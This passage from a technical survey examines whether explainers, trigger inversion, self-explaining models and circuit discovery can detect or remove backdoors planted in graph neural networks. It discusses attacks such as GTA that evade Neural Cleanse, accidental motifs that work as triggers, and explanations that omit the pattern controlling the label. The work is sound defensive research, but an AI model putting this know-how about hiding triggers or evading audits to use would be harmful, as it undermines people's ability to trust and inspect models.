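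Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, do without a generator. They give every possible edge its own probability, and every node a probability for each type, then use gradient ascent to adjust these numbers until graphs drawn from them score highly. During the search an edge can take any value between 0 and 1, as in GNNExplainer's soft mask. Apart from some penalties on size and shape, the objective is

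$$\max_G \; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, before it becomes a probability, and $\psi(G)$ is the model's representation of the whole graph. The vector $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average representation of the training graphs in class $c$, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term, which keeps the generated graph realistic. When Wang and Shen removed that term, the graphs for the mutagenic class had much higher raw scores but no nitro groups.

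Wang and Shen's verification study shows what a generated graph can reveal. One of their models sorted graphs by which coloured motif they contained, and classified 99.6% of test graphs correctly. For a motif called House-X, a variant of the five-node house, the generated graph didn't match the motif, yet the model gave it a probability of 1 of being House-X. They guessed that the model relied only on how many neighbours of other colours each node had. They found eight false motifs that met the same condition and attached each one to 5,000 graphs. The model classified between 55% and 88% of the graphs with each false motif as House-X, compared with 99.8% for the real motif.

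The guessed rule may not be exact, since motifs that break it might also fool the model. But the generated graph exposed a real weakness. Anyone could use one of the eight false motifs as a trigger, even though nobody had planted a backdoor.

### Would a planted backdoor show up?

Neither team tested its explainer on a backdoored GNN, and nobody else seems to have published such a test, so we can only reason from how the methods work.

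The attacker has trained the model to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the target label, so a search for strong evidence might find it. GNNInterpreter is more likely to find it than XGNN because it maximises the raw score, which can keep rising after the probability has reached 1. XGNN's reward stops rising once ordinary class patterns have made the model certain. Ordinary patterns are enough to do this on MUTAG, where GNNInterpreter's graph for the mutagenic class had five nitro groups and a probability of 1.

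The target label might also be one that the model assigns by default. The graph GNNInterpreter generated for the non-mutagenic class had no distinctive pattern, but the model still assigned it to that class with a probability of 1. If an attacker chose that label as the target, many harmless graphs would satisfy the search.

Another problem is that GNNInterpreter's similarity term requires training data, which someone with only the model doesn't have. They could compute the average from their own clean graphs, but the term would then favour graphs that resemble clean ones and might steer the search away from the trigger. If they left the term out, they might get a strange pattern with a very high score. A backdoor would look like this, but Wang and Shen got the same kind of result from a model that nobody had backdoored.

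A search can also find the trigger and still appear to have failed, because the trigger needs a host graph and these explainers don't provide one. In the toy model, the total rises with every added edge, so a search for the highest total always returns a graph in which every pair of nodes has an edge. With a limit of four nodes, this graph is the trigger, but its total is only 64, so the label is "harmful". With a limit of six nodes, the total is 216 and the label is "harmless", but the pattern is bigger than the trigger.

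Yue, Qu and Gan (2025), in *GIN-Graph*, also criticise existing model-level explainers for producing invalid graphs and lacking reliability.

### Searching for the smallest change

Trigger inversion does use host graphs. It searches for the smallest change that sends many different inputs to the same label. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, is for image classifiers, and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how it works. For each label, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to images from all the other classes. A label that needs an unusually small patch is probably the attacker's target. If $s_y$ is the size of the patch for label $y$, the test is

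$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\left|\min_y s_y - \text{med}(s)\right|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}$$

where $\text{med}(s)$ is the median size and $\text{MAD}(s)$ is the median distance from that median. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

This test can't work on the many graph datasets that have only two classes. Two values always lie equally far from their median, so the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the model has learned.

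Finding the change is also harder on graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't change slightly as a pixel can. Even ten nodes allow 35 trillion sets of edges. Positions also don't correspond between graphs, so the search has to decide where to put the trigger. In the ten-node ring, there are 210 ways to choose four nodes for the trigger. The trigger works in 200 of them. It fails in the ten where the nodes are consecutive, because the ring already contains three of the trigger's edges and the total reaches only 136.

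The defender doesn't know the trigger's size, so inversion looks for the smallest change that works, which may not be the attacker's trigger. In the earlier counterfactual example, adding four edges from node 1 is enough to change the plain ring's label. An inversion method that measured the size of a change by its number of edges would therefore report those four edges instead of the six-edge trigger.

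### An early test on graphs

Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs in 2020 to see whether it would catch their own attack, GTA. For each label $y$, they searched for the trigger $g$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{G \in D_{\ne y}} \min_{s \subset G} \Delta(g, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G_{s \to g}) = y$$

The set $D_{\ne y}$ contains clean graphs from the other classes, and $G_{s \to g}$ is the graph $G$ with the trigger in place of its subgraph $s$. The term $\Delta$ adds up the differences in features and connections between the trigger's nodes and the nodes they replace. The inner minimum selects the position in each graph where $\Delta$ is smallest, so the graphs don't need to be aligned.

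They ran the search on a clean model, a model with a GTA backdoor and two models with simpler backdoors that reuse one trigger. Each search used 100 graphs from each class of a two-class toxicity dataset. They then tested statistically whether the target label was easier to reach than the other label, as it should be in a backdoored model. The table shows the p-values. A very small p-value means that the results contradict this expectation.

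| Trigger the search allowed | Clean model | Simple backdoor 1 | Simple backdoor 2 | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same edges and features for all graphs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same edges, features vary | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Edges and features vary | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The models with simple backdoors both looked different from the clean model, while the model with the GTA backdoor looked much like it. The adapted method therefore failed against GTA, not graph backdoors in general.

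Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA goes undetected because each graph has its own shortcut to the target label. That can't be the whole explanation, because the search in the last row also allowed a separate trigger for each graph. With that much freedom, a search can probably change the label of most graphs with small edits in any model, backdoored or not. The experiment was also small, and even in the clean model one label took smaller edits to reach than the other.

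### What TrojAI found

The largest body of evidence on trigger inversion comes from the TrojAI programme and doesn't cover graph models. In TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions. It lists inversion results for 17 rounds, covering image, text and malware classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models. In 15 of the rounds, the best AUC was at least 0.9.

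Reese and colleagues also note that inversion assumes a small, fixed trigger and often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. GTA's triggers change from graph to graph, and DPGBA's resemble ordinary nodes, so neither attack offers good conditions for inversion. Techniques that worked on one kind of data also often failed on another, so good results for images are a poor guide to graphs.

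Some of TrojAI's successful detectors didn't recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO, a detector for text models, lists words that might belong to the trigger, though they may not activate the backdoor reliably. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Conversely, a pattern can work well without being a planted trigger. In object detection, researchers found patches that fooled normally trained models more than half of the time. The patches they recovered from backdoored models sometimes worked only 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone couldn't distinguish backdoored models from normal ones. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans", and the false House-X motifs are examples in graphs.

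Ex-Ray, a tool from the programme, is meant to tell planted triggers from natural ones. If a recovered trigger changes mostly the same internal features that already separate the two classes, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A similar check might help with graphs, where a recovered "trigger" for the mutagenic class could simply be a nitro group.

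### DMGNN: removing triggers from the training graph

Two methods from 2024 use explanations to find triggers and then remove their effect. DMGNN, by Sui and colleagues, is for node classification and needs the poisoned training data, so it can't help someone who has only the model.

One method generates counterfactual explanations by diffusion. It adds noise to a graph by randomly changing edges, then trains a network to turn the noisy graph into one that resembles the original but gets a different label. To identify the target label, it tries each label in turn. A subgraph associated with the target label should make the model assign that label to nodes from all the other classes. Subgraphs associated with other labels should change nodes to those labels less consistently.

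These explanations vary too much to remove the trigger cleanly, so a second stage narrows them down. It repeatedly removes noise from random graphs until the model predicts the target label with at least 90% confidence. It then deletes the candidate subgraph whose removal makes the model most confident of a different label.

Across three attacks on four networks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86–96% to 0.5–2.5%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.4 percentage points. RIGBD, the edge-dropping defence, left an average ASR of 8.7% in the same tests.

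The main results don't compare the deleted subgraphs with the real triggers. However, one experiment suggests the first stage alone selects a lot of clean material. Without the second stage, DPGBA's ASR still fell sharply, but accuracy on Pubmed was over 20% lower than with the full method. Clean-label triggers would probably also be a problem for DMGNN, because removing one may not change the training node's label.

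### Recovering a trigger from the model

*No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the model-only case. Its method for graph classification, GCLEANER, needs the trained model and a small number of clean graphs, but no poisoned ones.

It relies on a side effect of backdoors. In a clean model, adding a trigger barely changed how similar the model's representations of different graphs were, with the average rising from 0.37 to 0.42. In models with four kinds of backdoor, it rose from between 0.42 and 0.50 to between 0.79 and 0.91. GCLEANER therefore searches for a subgraph that makes different graphs look alike to the model:

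1. Use GNNExplainer to find the least important nodes in each clean graph.
2. Replace them with a small subgraph from a generator network.
3. Train the generator until graphs with the new subgraph have similar representations.

The loss for the third step is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{p,q} \max\left(0,\; T - \cos(h_p, h_q)\right)$$

where $\theta$ holds the generator's parameters, $h_p$ and $h_q$ are the representations of two graphs with the generated subgraph, and $T$ is the similarity to aim for. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign in front of the cosine, which would make the representations less similar.) The defender doesn't need to know the target label or the trigger's size. Replacing only unimportant nodes leaves the evidence for the original label in place, so the new subgraph has to outweigh it.

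GCLEANER then makes the model unlearn the recovered trigger. It retrains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, using a copy of the model fine-tuned on clean graphs as a reference for ordinary predictions. Another loss term keeps the model relying on the same nodes in both cases, as measured by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on four datasets. The repair lowered the ASR from between 77% and 100% to between 0% and 6.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. The defender had clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset, or about 60 graphs for AIDS. With 1%, the ASR still fell below 10%. When the researchers repaired AIDS models using graphs from a different dataset, the ASR was between 9% and 13%, and accuracy was between 88% and 93%.

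They also measured how closely the recovered triggers matched the real ones by comparing the model's representations of graphs containing one or the other. The table compares subgraphs placed on the least important nodes with subgraphs placed at random. Sub-BA uses random subgraphs as triggers, Exp-BA uses an explainer to choose the trigger's position, and Motif-BA uses motifs.

| Attack | Placement | Similarity to real trigger | ASR of recovered trigger | ASR of real trigger after repair |
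|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-BA | Least important | 0.63 | 98% | 6.6% |
| Sub-BA | Random | 0.69 | 96% | 15.3% |
| GTA | Least important | 0.62 | 100% | 2.0% |
| GTA | Random | 0.81 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Exp-BA | Least important | 0.69 | 98% | 6.8% |
| Exp-BA | Random | 0.76 | 89% | 19.1% |
| Motif-BA | Least important | 0.64 | 80% | 4.1% |
| Motif-BA | Random | 0.56 | 82% | 30.8% |

The recovered triggers worked well, but they weren't close copies. Graphs with the real trigger had a similarity of at least 0.79 to one another, but only 0.62–0.69 to graphs with the recovered trigger when the explainer chose the position. Even a high similarity wouldn't show that the two triggers shared any edges, because very different subgraphs can have similar representations.

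Zhang and colleagues argue that random placement gives worse repairs because it tends to find natural weaknesses that aren't representative of the backdoor. But the similarity scores don't support this, since random placement produced a trigger more similar to the real one for three of the four attacks. A better explanation may be that a subgraph on unimportant nodes, like a real trigger, has to outweigh all the ordinary evidence, so unlearning it weakens the backdoor more.

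The figures for DMGNN and GCLEANER come from the methods' creators, and the two papers share four authors. Other teams that tested RIGBD did not get its near-perfect results, so an independent test of DMGNN and GCLEANER would be valuable.

### A working trigger or the attacker's trigger

A pattern that works as a trigger may be enough to repair a model, even if it isn't the attacker's trigger. GCLEANER reduced the real trigger's ASR to a few per cent using recovered triggers that were only moderately similar to it. In the toy model, the four-edge hub and the attacker's six-edge trigger both work by giving a few nodes many neighbours, so training the model to ignore one could well weaken the other.

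A pattern that changes the model's predictions shows that the model can be manipulated, but it is much weaker evidence that someone planted a backdoor. One check is to train a second model for the same task on trusted data and try the pattern on it. If the pattern works on both models, it is probably exploiting a natural weakness. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor is more likely but not certain, because two clean models can also have different weaknesses.

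An investigator who wants to know which past inputs carried the trigger needs more than a working pattern. Suppose they recover the four-edge hub from the toy model and search the stored graphs for it. The hub gives node 1 six neighbours, but no node in the ring with the attacker's trigger has more than five, so the search would miss every ring the attacker used. To find those rings, the investigator would need the trigger itself or the rule that makes both patterns work.

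## Do self-explaining models or a look at the model's internals do better?

The explainers described so far try to work out, after training, what a GNN relied on. A self-explainable GNN instead selects a subgraph and then predicts from it. Researchers can also trace which internal connections in an ordinary GNN produce a prediction. Both approaches look promising for backdoors, but almost all the evidence comes from models without backdoors.

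### Select first, then predict

A self-explainable GNN has two parts, usually both GNNs. The extractor $e$ scores each node or edge between 0 and 1 and passes on the high-scoring part of the graph. The classifier $c$ predicts from what it receives:

$$f(G) = c(e(G))$$

The two parts train together. In SMGNN, one such model, the loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} + \frac{\lambda}{|V|} \sum_{u \in V} p_u$$

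where $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the usual prediction error, $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the size penalty.

In this design, the classifier sees only the selected subgraph, which seems to solve the problem of a separate explainer being wrong about what the model used. If a trigger changes the label, it should be in that subgraph, where an investigator can find it.

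But the extractor processes the whole graph, including any trigger, before it selects anything. In some designs, the classifier also receives more than the explanation. GSAT, another common model, pushes the scores of unimportant nodes towards a baseline instead of zero. The baseline was 0.3 or 0.7 in the GSAT experiments described below, so nodes outside the reported explanation could still send weakened messages.

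### The smallest subgraph with the right label

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss in this kind of training is lowest when the extractor returns a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that has the same label as the whole graph. This result assumes that the model predicts perfectly, that every score is all or nothing, and that the classifier gives the true label to any graph, even a fragment.

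If the label depends on whether a motif is present, the trivial explanation is the motif. This is encouraging for explaining backdoors, because a fixed trigger is a kind of motif.

For other rules, a trivial explanation can reveal very little. Suppose one model labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and another does so only if every node has a neighbour. Both label the plain ten-node ring positive, and any single edge is a trivial explanation for both, so the explanations can't distinguish the two rules.

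Backdoored models could have a similar problem, although the paper doesn't discuss them. Suppose a trigger makes a model label mutagenic molecules "non-mutagenic", and the model also gives that label to a single carbon atom. For a molecule with both a nitro group and the trigger, the smallest subgraph with that label is one carbon atom. The explanation would omit the trigger even though the model had met its training objective perfectly.

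A prime implicant explanation avoids this by guaranteeing the prediction. It is a subgraph $R$ that keeps the label however much of the original graph one adds back, with no smaller part of $R$ doing the same:

$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

The carbon atom fails this test because adding back the nitro group changes the label. If the model needs the whole trigger to override the nitro group, the trigger is the only explanation that passes.

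Such a guarantee is hard to compute. In general, checking a six-edge explanation of a 60-edge graph means running the model on every combination of the other 54 edges, or about 18 million billion graphs. The explanation can also be very large. If the rule is that every node must have a neighbour, the explanation must include an edge at every node, so a graph with 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 edges.

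Azzolin and colleagues propose a dual-channel model that combines a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear rule based on the sum of all the node features. The model used only the rule when the task was to decide whether red or blue nodes were more common, and only the GNN when the label depended on a motif. The linear rule might expose a feature-only trigger that works by raising a feature's total, but the researchers did not test any triggers.

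### Measuring sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if the prediction survives changes to the rest of the graph, and necessary if changes to the explanation itself alter the prediction. The 2025 paper turns both into scores:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = e^{-P_{out}}, \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-P_{in}}$$

Here $P_{out}$ is the probability that a random change outside $R$ alters the label, and $P_{in}$ is the probability that a random change inside $R$ does. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two. (The paper gives the highest possible necessity as 1, but with this formula it is 0.63.)

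The scores depend heavily on the changes a researcher chooses. When the six trigger edges are the explanation for the ring and each change deletes one edge, the toy model's label never changes, so sufficiency is 1, necessity is 0 and faithfulness is 0. If each change instead deletes either all the edges inside the explanation or all those outside it, the label always changes, so sufficiency is 0.37, necessity is 0.63 and faithfulness is 0.47.

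Trivial explanations can also score zero. If a model's prediction depends only on whether the graph has at least one edge, and the graph has several, deleting the reported edge doesn't change the prediction. Only an explanation that includes every edge has a necessity above zero, so the most faithful explanation is the whole graph.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in both the models and the metrics, and later work found a more serious problem.

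### When the explanation is only a code

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe graphs made of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. A self-explainable GNN can solve this task perfectly as follows:

1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.
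2. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node if there aren't.
3. The classifier predicts 1 if it receives the violet node and 0 if it receives the green one.

The explanation never contains a red or blue node, although only those nodes determine the label. Every graph has a green node and a violet node, so their presence doesn't help predict the label. The extractor has already predicted the label, and the node it selects only encodes that prediction.

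Ordinary training can produce this because the code incurs only a small size penalty. In a graph with five blue nodes, three red, one green and one violet, reporting four blue nodes would guarantee a blue majority, at a penalty of $0.4\lambda$. Reporting only the violet node reduces the penalty to $0.1\lambda$ and still gives the classifier enough information to predict the label. Reporting a single blue node would incur the same penalty, but nothing in the loss favours it over the violet one.

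Azzolin and colleagues proved that five common designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, can reach the lowest possible loss with such a code. The 2025 theorem ruled this out by assuming that the classifier gives every fragment its true label, but in practice the classifier can learn to attach any label to any fragment.

### Why faithfulness metrics miss it

The green node can score well on both fidelity− and fidelity+, which makes it appear both sufficient and necessary as an explanation. When the model receives only that node, the extractor selects it again because there are no red or blue nodes, and the label stays the same. When the green node is removed, the classifier no longer receives the node's code, and its prediction becomes uncertain.

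Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation and tries many different versions of the rest of the graph:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If the green node really explained the prediction, removing some red nodes wouldn't matter. But removing enough of them gives blue a majority and changes the label. Trying every version would take too long, so the researchers sampled 50 per graph, each with about half of the remaining nodes and edges missing.

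A trainer can also deliberately make a model give uninformative explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such models to test how often each metric rejected explanations they knew were wrong. The table gives the range across three types of model. The digit graphs come from images of handwritten numbers, and the sentence graphs are labelled as positive or negative in sentiment.

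| Test | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Mutagenicity | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (fidelity−) | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation (fidelity+) | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swap the rest for another graph's | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

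EST was the most reliable, but it still missed about half of the wrong explanations on two datasets. With more samples, its rejection rate on the red and blue graphs rose to about 65%. Some of those graphs are probably hard to flip at random. In a graph with 80 red nodes and 10 blue ones, for example, a random half of the nodes will almost never contain a blue majority.

High rejection rates can also mean that a test is too strict. When the explanations contained all the relevant information, EST rejected only 1–7% of them, while the swap test rejected 35–93%.

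The researchers then trained models normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. Some of these models also produced explanations that had little to do with the task:

| Data and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
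| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 77.9% | 75% | Single atoms |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

The last row shows a weakness of EST. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes because there is nothing left to vary, even though it doesn't identify which parts mattered.

### What this means for a backdoor audit

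Azzolin and colleagues studied sensitive attributes, not backdoors. In one experiment, they used coloured patches in the digit images to represent such an attribute. The explanations showed the digit but not the patches, yet swapping the patches' colours reduced accuracy from almost 100% to below 4%.

A trigger is also a small pattern that can control the label, so a backdoored self-explainable GNN could probably leave it out of its explanations in the same way. The study didn't test backdoors, but if this inference is right, an auditor shouldn't treat a harmless-looking explanation as evidence that a model is clean.

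EST might work well on a graph that contains a small trigger. Each sample keeps a given node or edge outside the explanation about half the time, so a four-node, six-edge trigger that the explanation omits would stay intact in only about one sample in 1,000. If the prediction depends on the whole trigger, it should change in some of the 50 samples. But a clean graph has no trigger to remove, so the test can't reveal a dormant backdoor there.

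EST can also reject a correct explanation. The toy model needs most of the ring as well as the trigger, so deleting half the ring changes the label even if all six trigger edges remain. A rejection shows that something outside the explanation affects the label but doesn't identify it.

### Explanations that change when the model reads them

Self-explainable GNNs can also give inconsistent explanations. If an investigator feeds a model's explanation back into the same model, the extractor may select different edges. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its two nodes, which depend on the surrounding edges. Weakening those edges changes the representations and may change the score.

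They suggest that some edges score consistently high or low because of their own nodes' features, while other edges' scores depend mainly on their surroundings. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* also found that the inconsistency mostly affects unimportant features.

The remedy that Tai and colleagues propose is to reduce the scores of unstable edges:

$$\tilde{m}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\, |m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}|\right) m^{(1)}_{ij}\right)$$

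Here $m^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $m^{(2)}_{ij}$ are an edge's scores in the first and second runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4, so it now ranks below an edge whose score stays at 0.7. Across four types of model and four datasets, the correction improved the ranking of known important edges in all 16 cases, raising the AUC by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added only 4–6% to the computation.

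This might help separate a trigger from clean edges around it, but none of the tests involved a backdoor. The correction could also suppress a trigger whose scores depend on its host graph. A stable explanation can still be wrong, as in the earlier example, where the extractor selects the green node again when given only that node.

Changing the size penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that weak penalties leave redundant edges in explanations, so the explanations differ between models trained with different random seeds. Strong penalties encourage codes like the violet node and can reduce accuracy. In one of the 2026 tests, the strongest penalty lowered SMGNN's accuracy from about 95–97% to 81% and made even the important edges less stable.

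### Finding a circuit in a GNN

A researcher can look for the part of the model that produced a prediction instead of the part of the input graph that mattered to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components of the model, such as neurons, and its edges show how information flows between them. A circuit therefore differs from an explanatory subgraph, which is part of the input graph.

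He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) developed MINAR, which they believe is the first automated method for finding circuits in GNNs. MINAR scores the connections between individual neurons. A GNN applies the same neurons to every node of the input graph, so each neuron has one activation per node. MINAR averages over these activations to give each connection a single score.

The direct way to score a connection is to remove it and run the model again, but that takes one run per connection. MINAR estimates the effect by comparing a normal input with a corrupted one, which has the same nodes and edges but different features. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

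$$s_{ij} = \left|\, \text{mean}_{G, v} \left[ (z'_{i,v} - z_{i,v})\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j} \right] \right|$$

where $z_{i,v}$ and $z'_{i,v}$ are neuron $i$'s activations at node $v$ for the normal and corrupted inputs. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and the derivative shows how sensitive it is to neuron $j$. MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths between the model's input and output, starting with the highest-scoring connections.

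He and colleagues test whether a circuit is sufficient by running it without the rest of the model, and whether it is necessary by removing it from the full model.

Their clearest result is for a two-layer GNN trained to find shortest distances from a source node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's distance:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \left(d_u + w_{uv}\right)$$

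where $d_u$ is the current distance to neighbour $u$ and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between them. Out of 18,240 connections, MINAR recovered a circuit of just ten, the smallest that theory predicted for this model. Alone, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full model's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the error rose to about 21,871.

MINAR also exposed a rule that ordinary tests had missed. The researchers trained a similar model to predict distances and, separately, whether a path to each node existed. The model answered the second question correctly for every test node, but the 11-connection circuit showed that it hadn't learned a separate method for doing so. It computed

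$$\text{output} = -0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance}) + 2.6463$$

so it treated a node as reachable if the internal distance was below about 9. A backdoor is likewise a rule that tests on clean data don't reveal, which makes this the most encouraging result for finding backdoors. But the researchers still had to inspect the weights by hand to understand the shortcut.

The training method made these small circuits easier to find by penalising large weights and gradually removing unnecessary connections. The distance model performed well after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the final small circuit did not work well on its own until about round 3,000. Before that, the working circuit was much larger.

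He and colleagues also tried MINAR on a less sparse GNN, with 99,712 connections, trained for seven graph algorithms. The circuits for related tasks overlapped considerably, including those for three algorithms that use edge lengths. (The paper's printed formulas for necessity and sufficiency on this model appear to have a sign error, since they would give the best circuits the lowest overall scores.) A backdoor's circuit might similarly share connections with the circuits for ordinary predictions, and removing it would then damage those predictions too.

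### Has anyone located a graph backdoor this way?

No published study appears to have located a backdoor in a GNN's neurons or activations. Activation clustering flags suspicious graphs, but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible. *MADE* (2024) compares its graph defence with a method from image models that prunes neurons unusually sensitive to small perturbations. Pruning could repair a GNN without showing how the trigger produces the target label.

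Research on other kinds of neural networks gives some reason for optimism. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) notes that pruning a particular group of neurons can erase a backdoor, but describes finding those neurons as an open challenge. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that some neurons in a backdoored game-playing agent had clearly different activations when the agent could see the trigger than when it could see its goal. That alone doesn't show that these neurons caused the backdoored behaviour, because different inputs normally produce different activations.

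The toy model shows why there may be no separate "backdoor neuron". It counts neighbours and adds up the squares in the same way whether or not the ring contains the trigger. Removing either step would disable the backdoor but also break the model's ordinary computation.

### What an experiment would need to show

A convincing experiment would compare a GNN that has a known trigger with clean models trained on the same task. After finding a candidate circuit on some graphs, the researchers would test it on others. The results below would be good evidence that the circuit carries the backdoor.

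| Change | Test graph | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | Other class, with trigger | The original label returns |
| Remove the circuit | Clean, any class | The label stays the same |
| Copy in the circuit's activations from a graph with the trigger | Other class, clean | The target label appears |
| Remove the same number of random connections | Other class, with trigger | The target label remains |

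The tests on clean graphs matter because a circuit could be what the model uses to recognise the target class. Removing it would then stop the backdoor, but also stop the model from labelling clean members of the class correctly.

MINAR would need changes for this experiment because it compares inputs with the same nodes and edges, while most graph triggers add edges and some add nodes. For a GNN that accepts edge weights, researchers could include the trigger's edges in both versions and set their weights to zero in the clean version. Feature-only triggers would be easier to test because they leave the graph's structure unchanged.

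The researchers would also have to show what activates the circuit. They could repeat the earlier edge swap, which breaks up the trigger but preserves neighbour counts. If the circuit responded just as strongly afterwards, it would be detecting those counts rather than the exact trigger.

Even a successful experiment wouldn't immediately help someone who has only a suspect model, because they would have no graph with the trigger to compare with a clean one. They could use a pattern recovered by trigger inversion, but the circuit they found would then explain the model's response to that pattern, which may not be the attacker's trigger.
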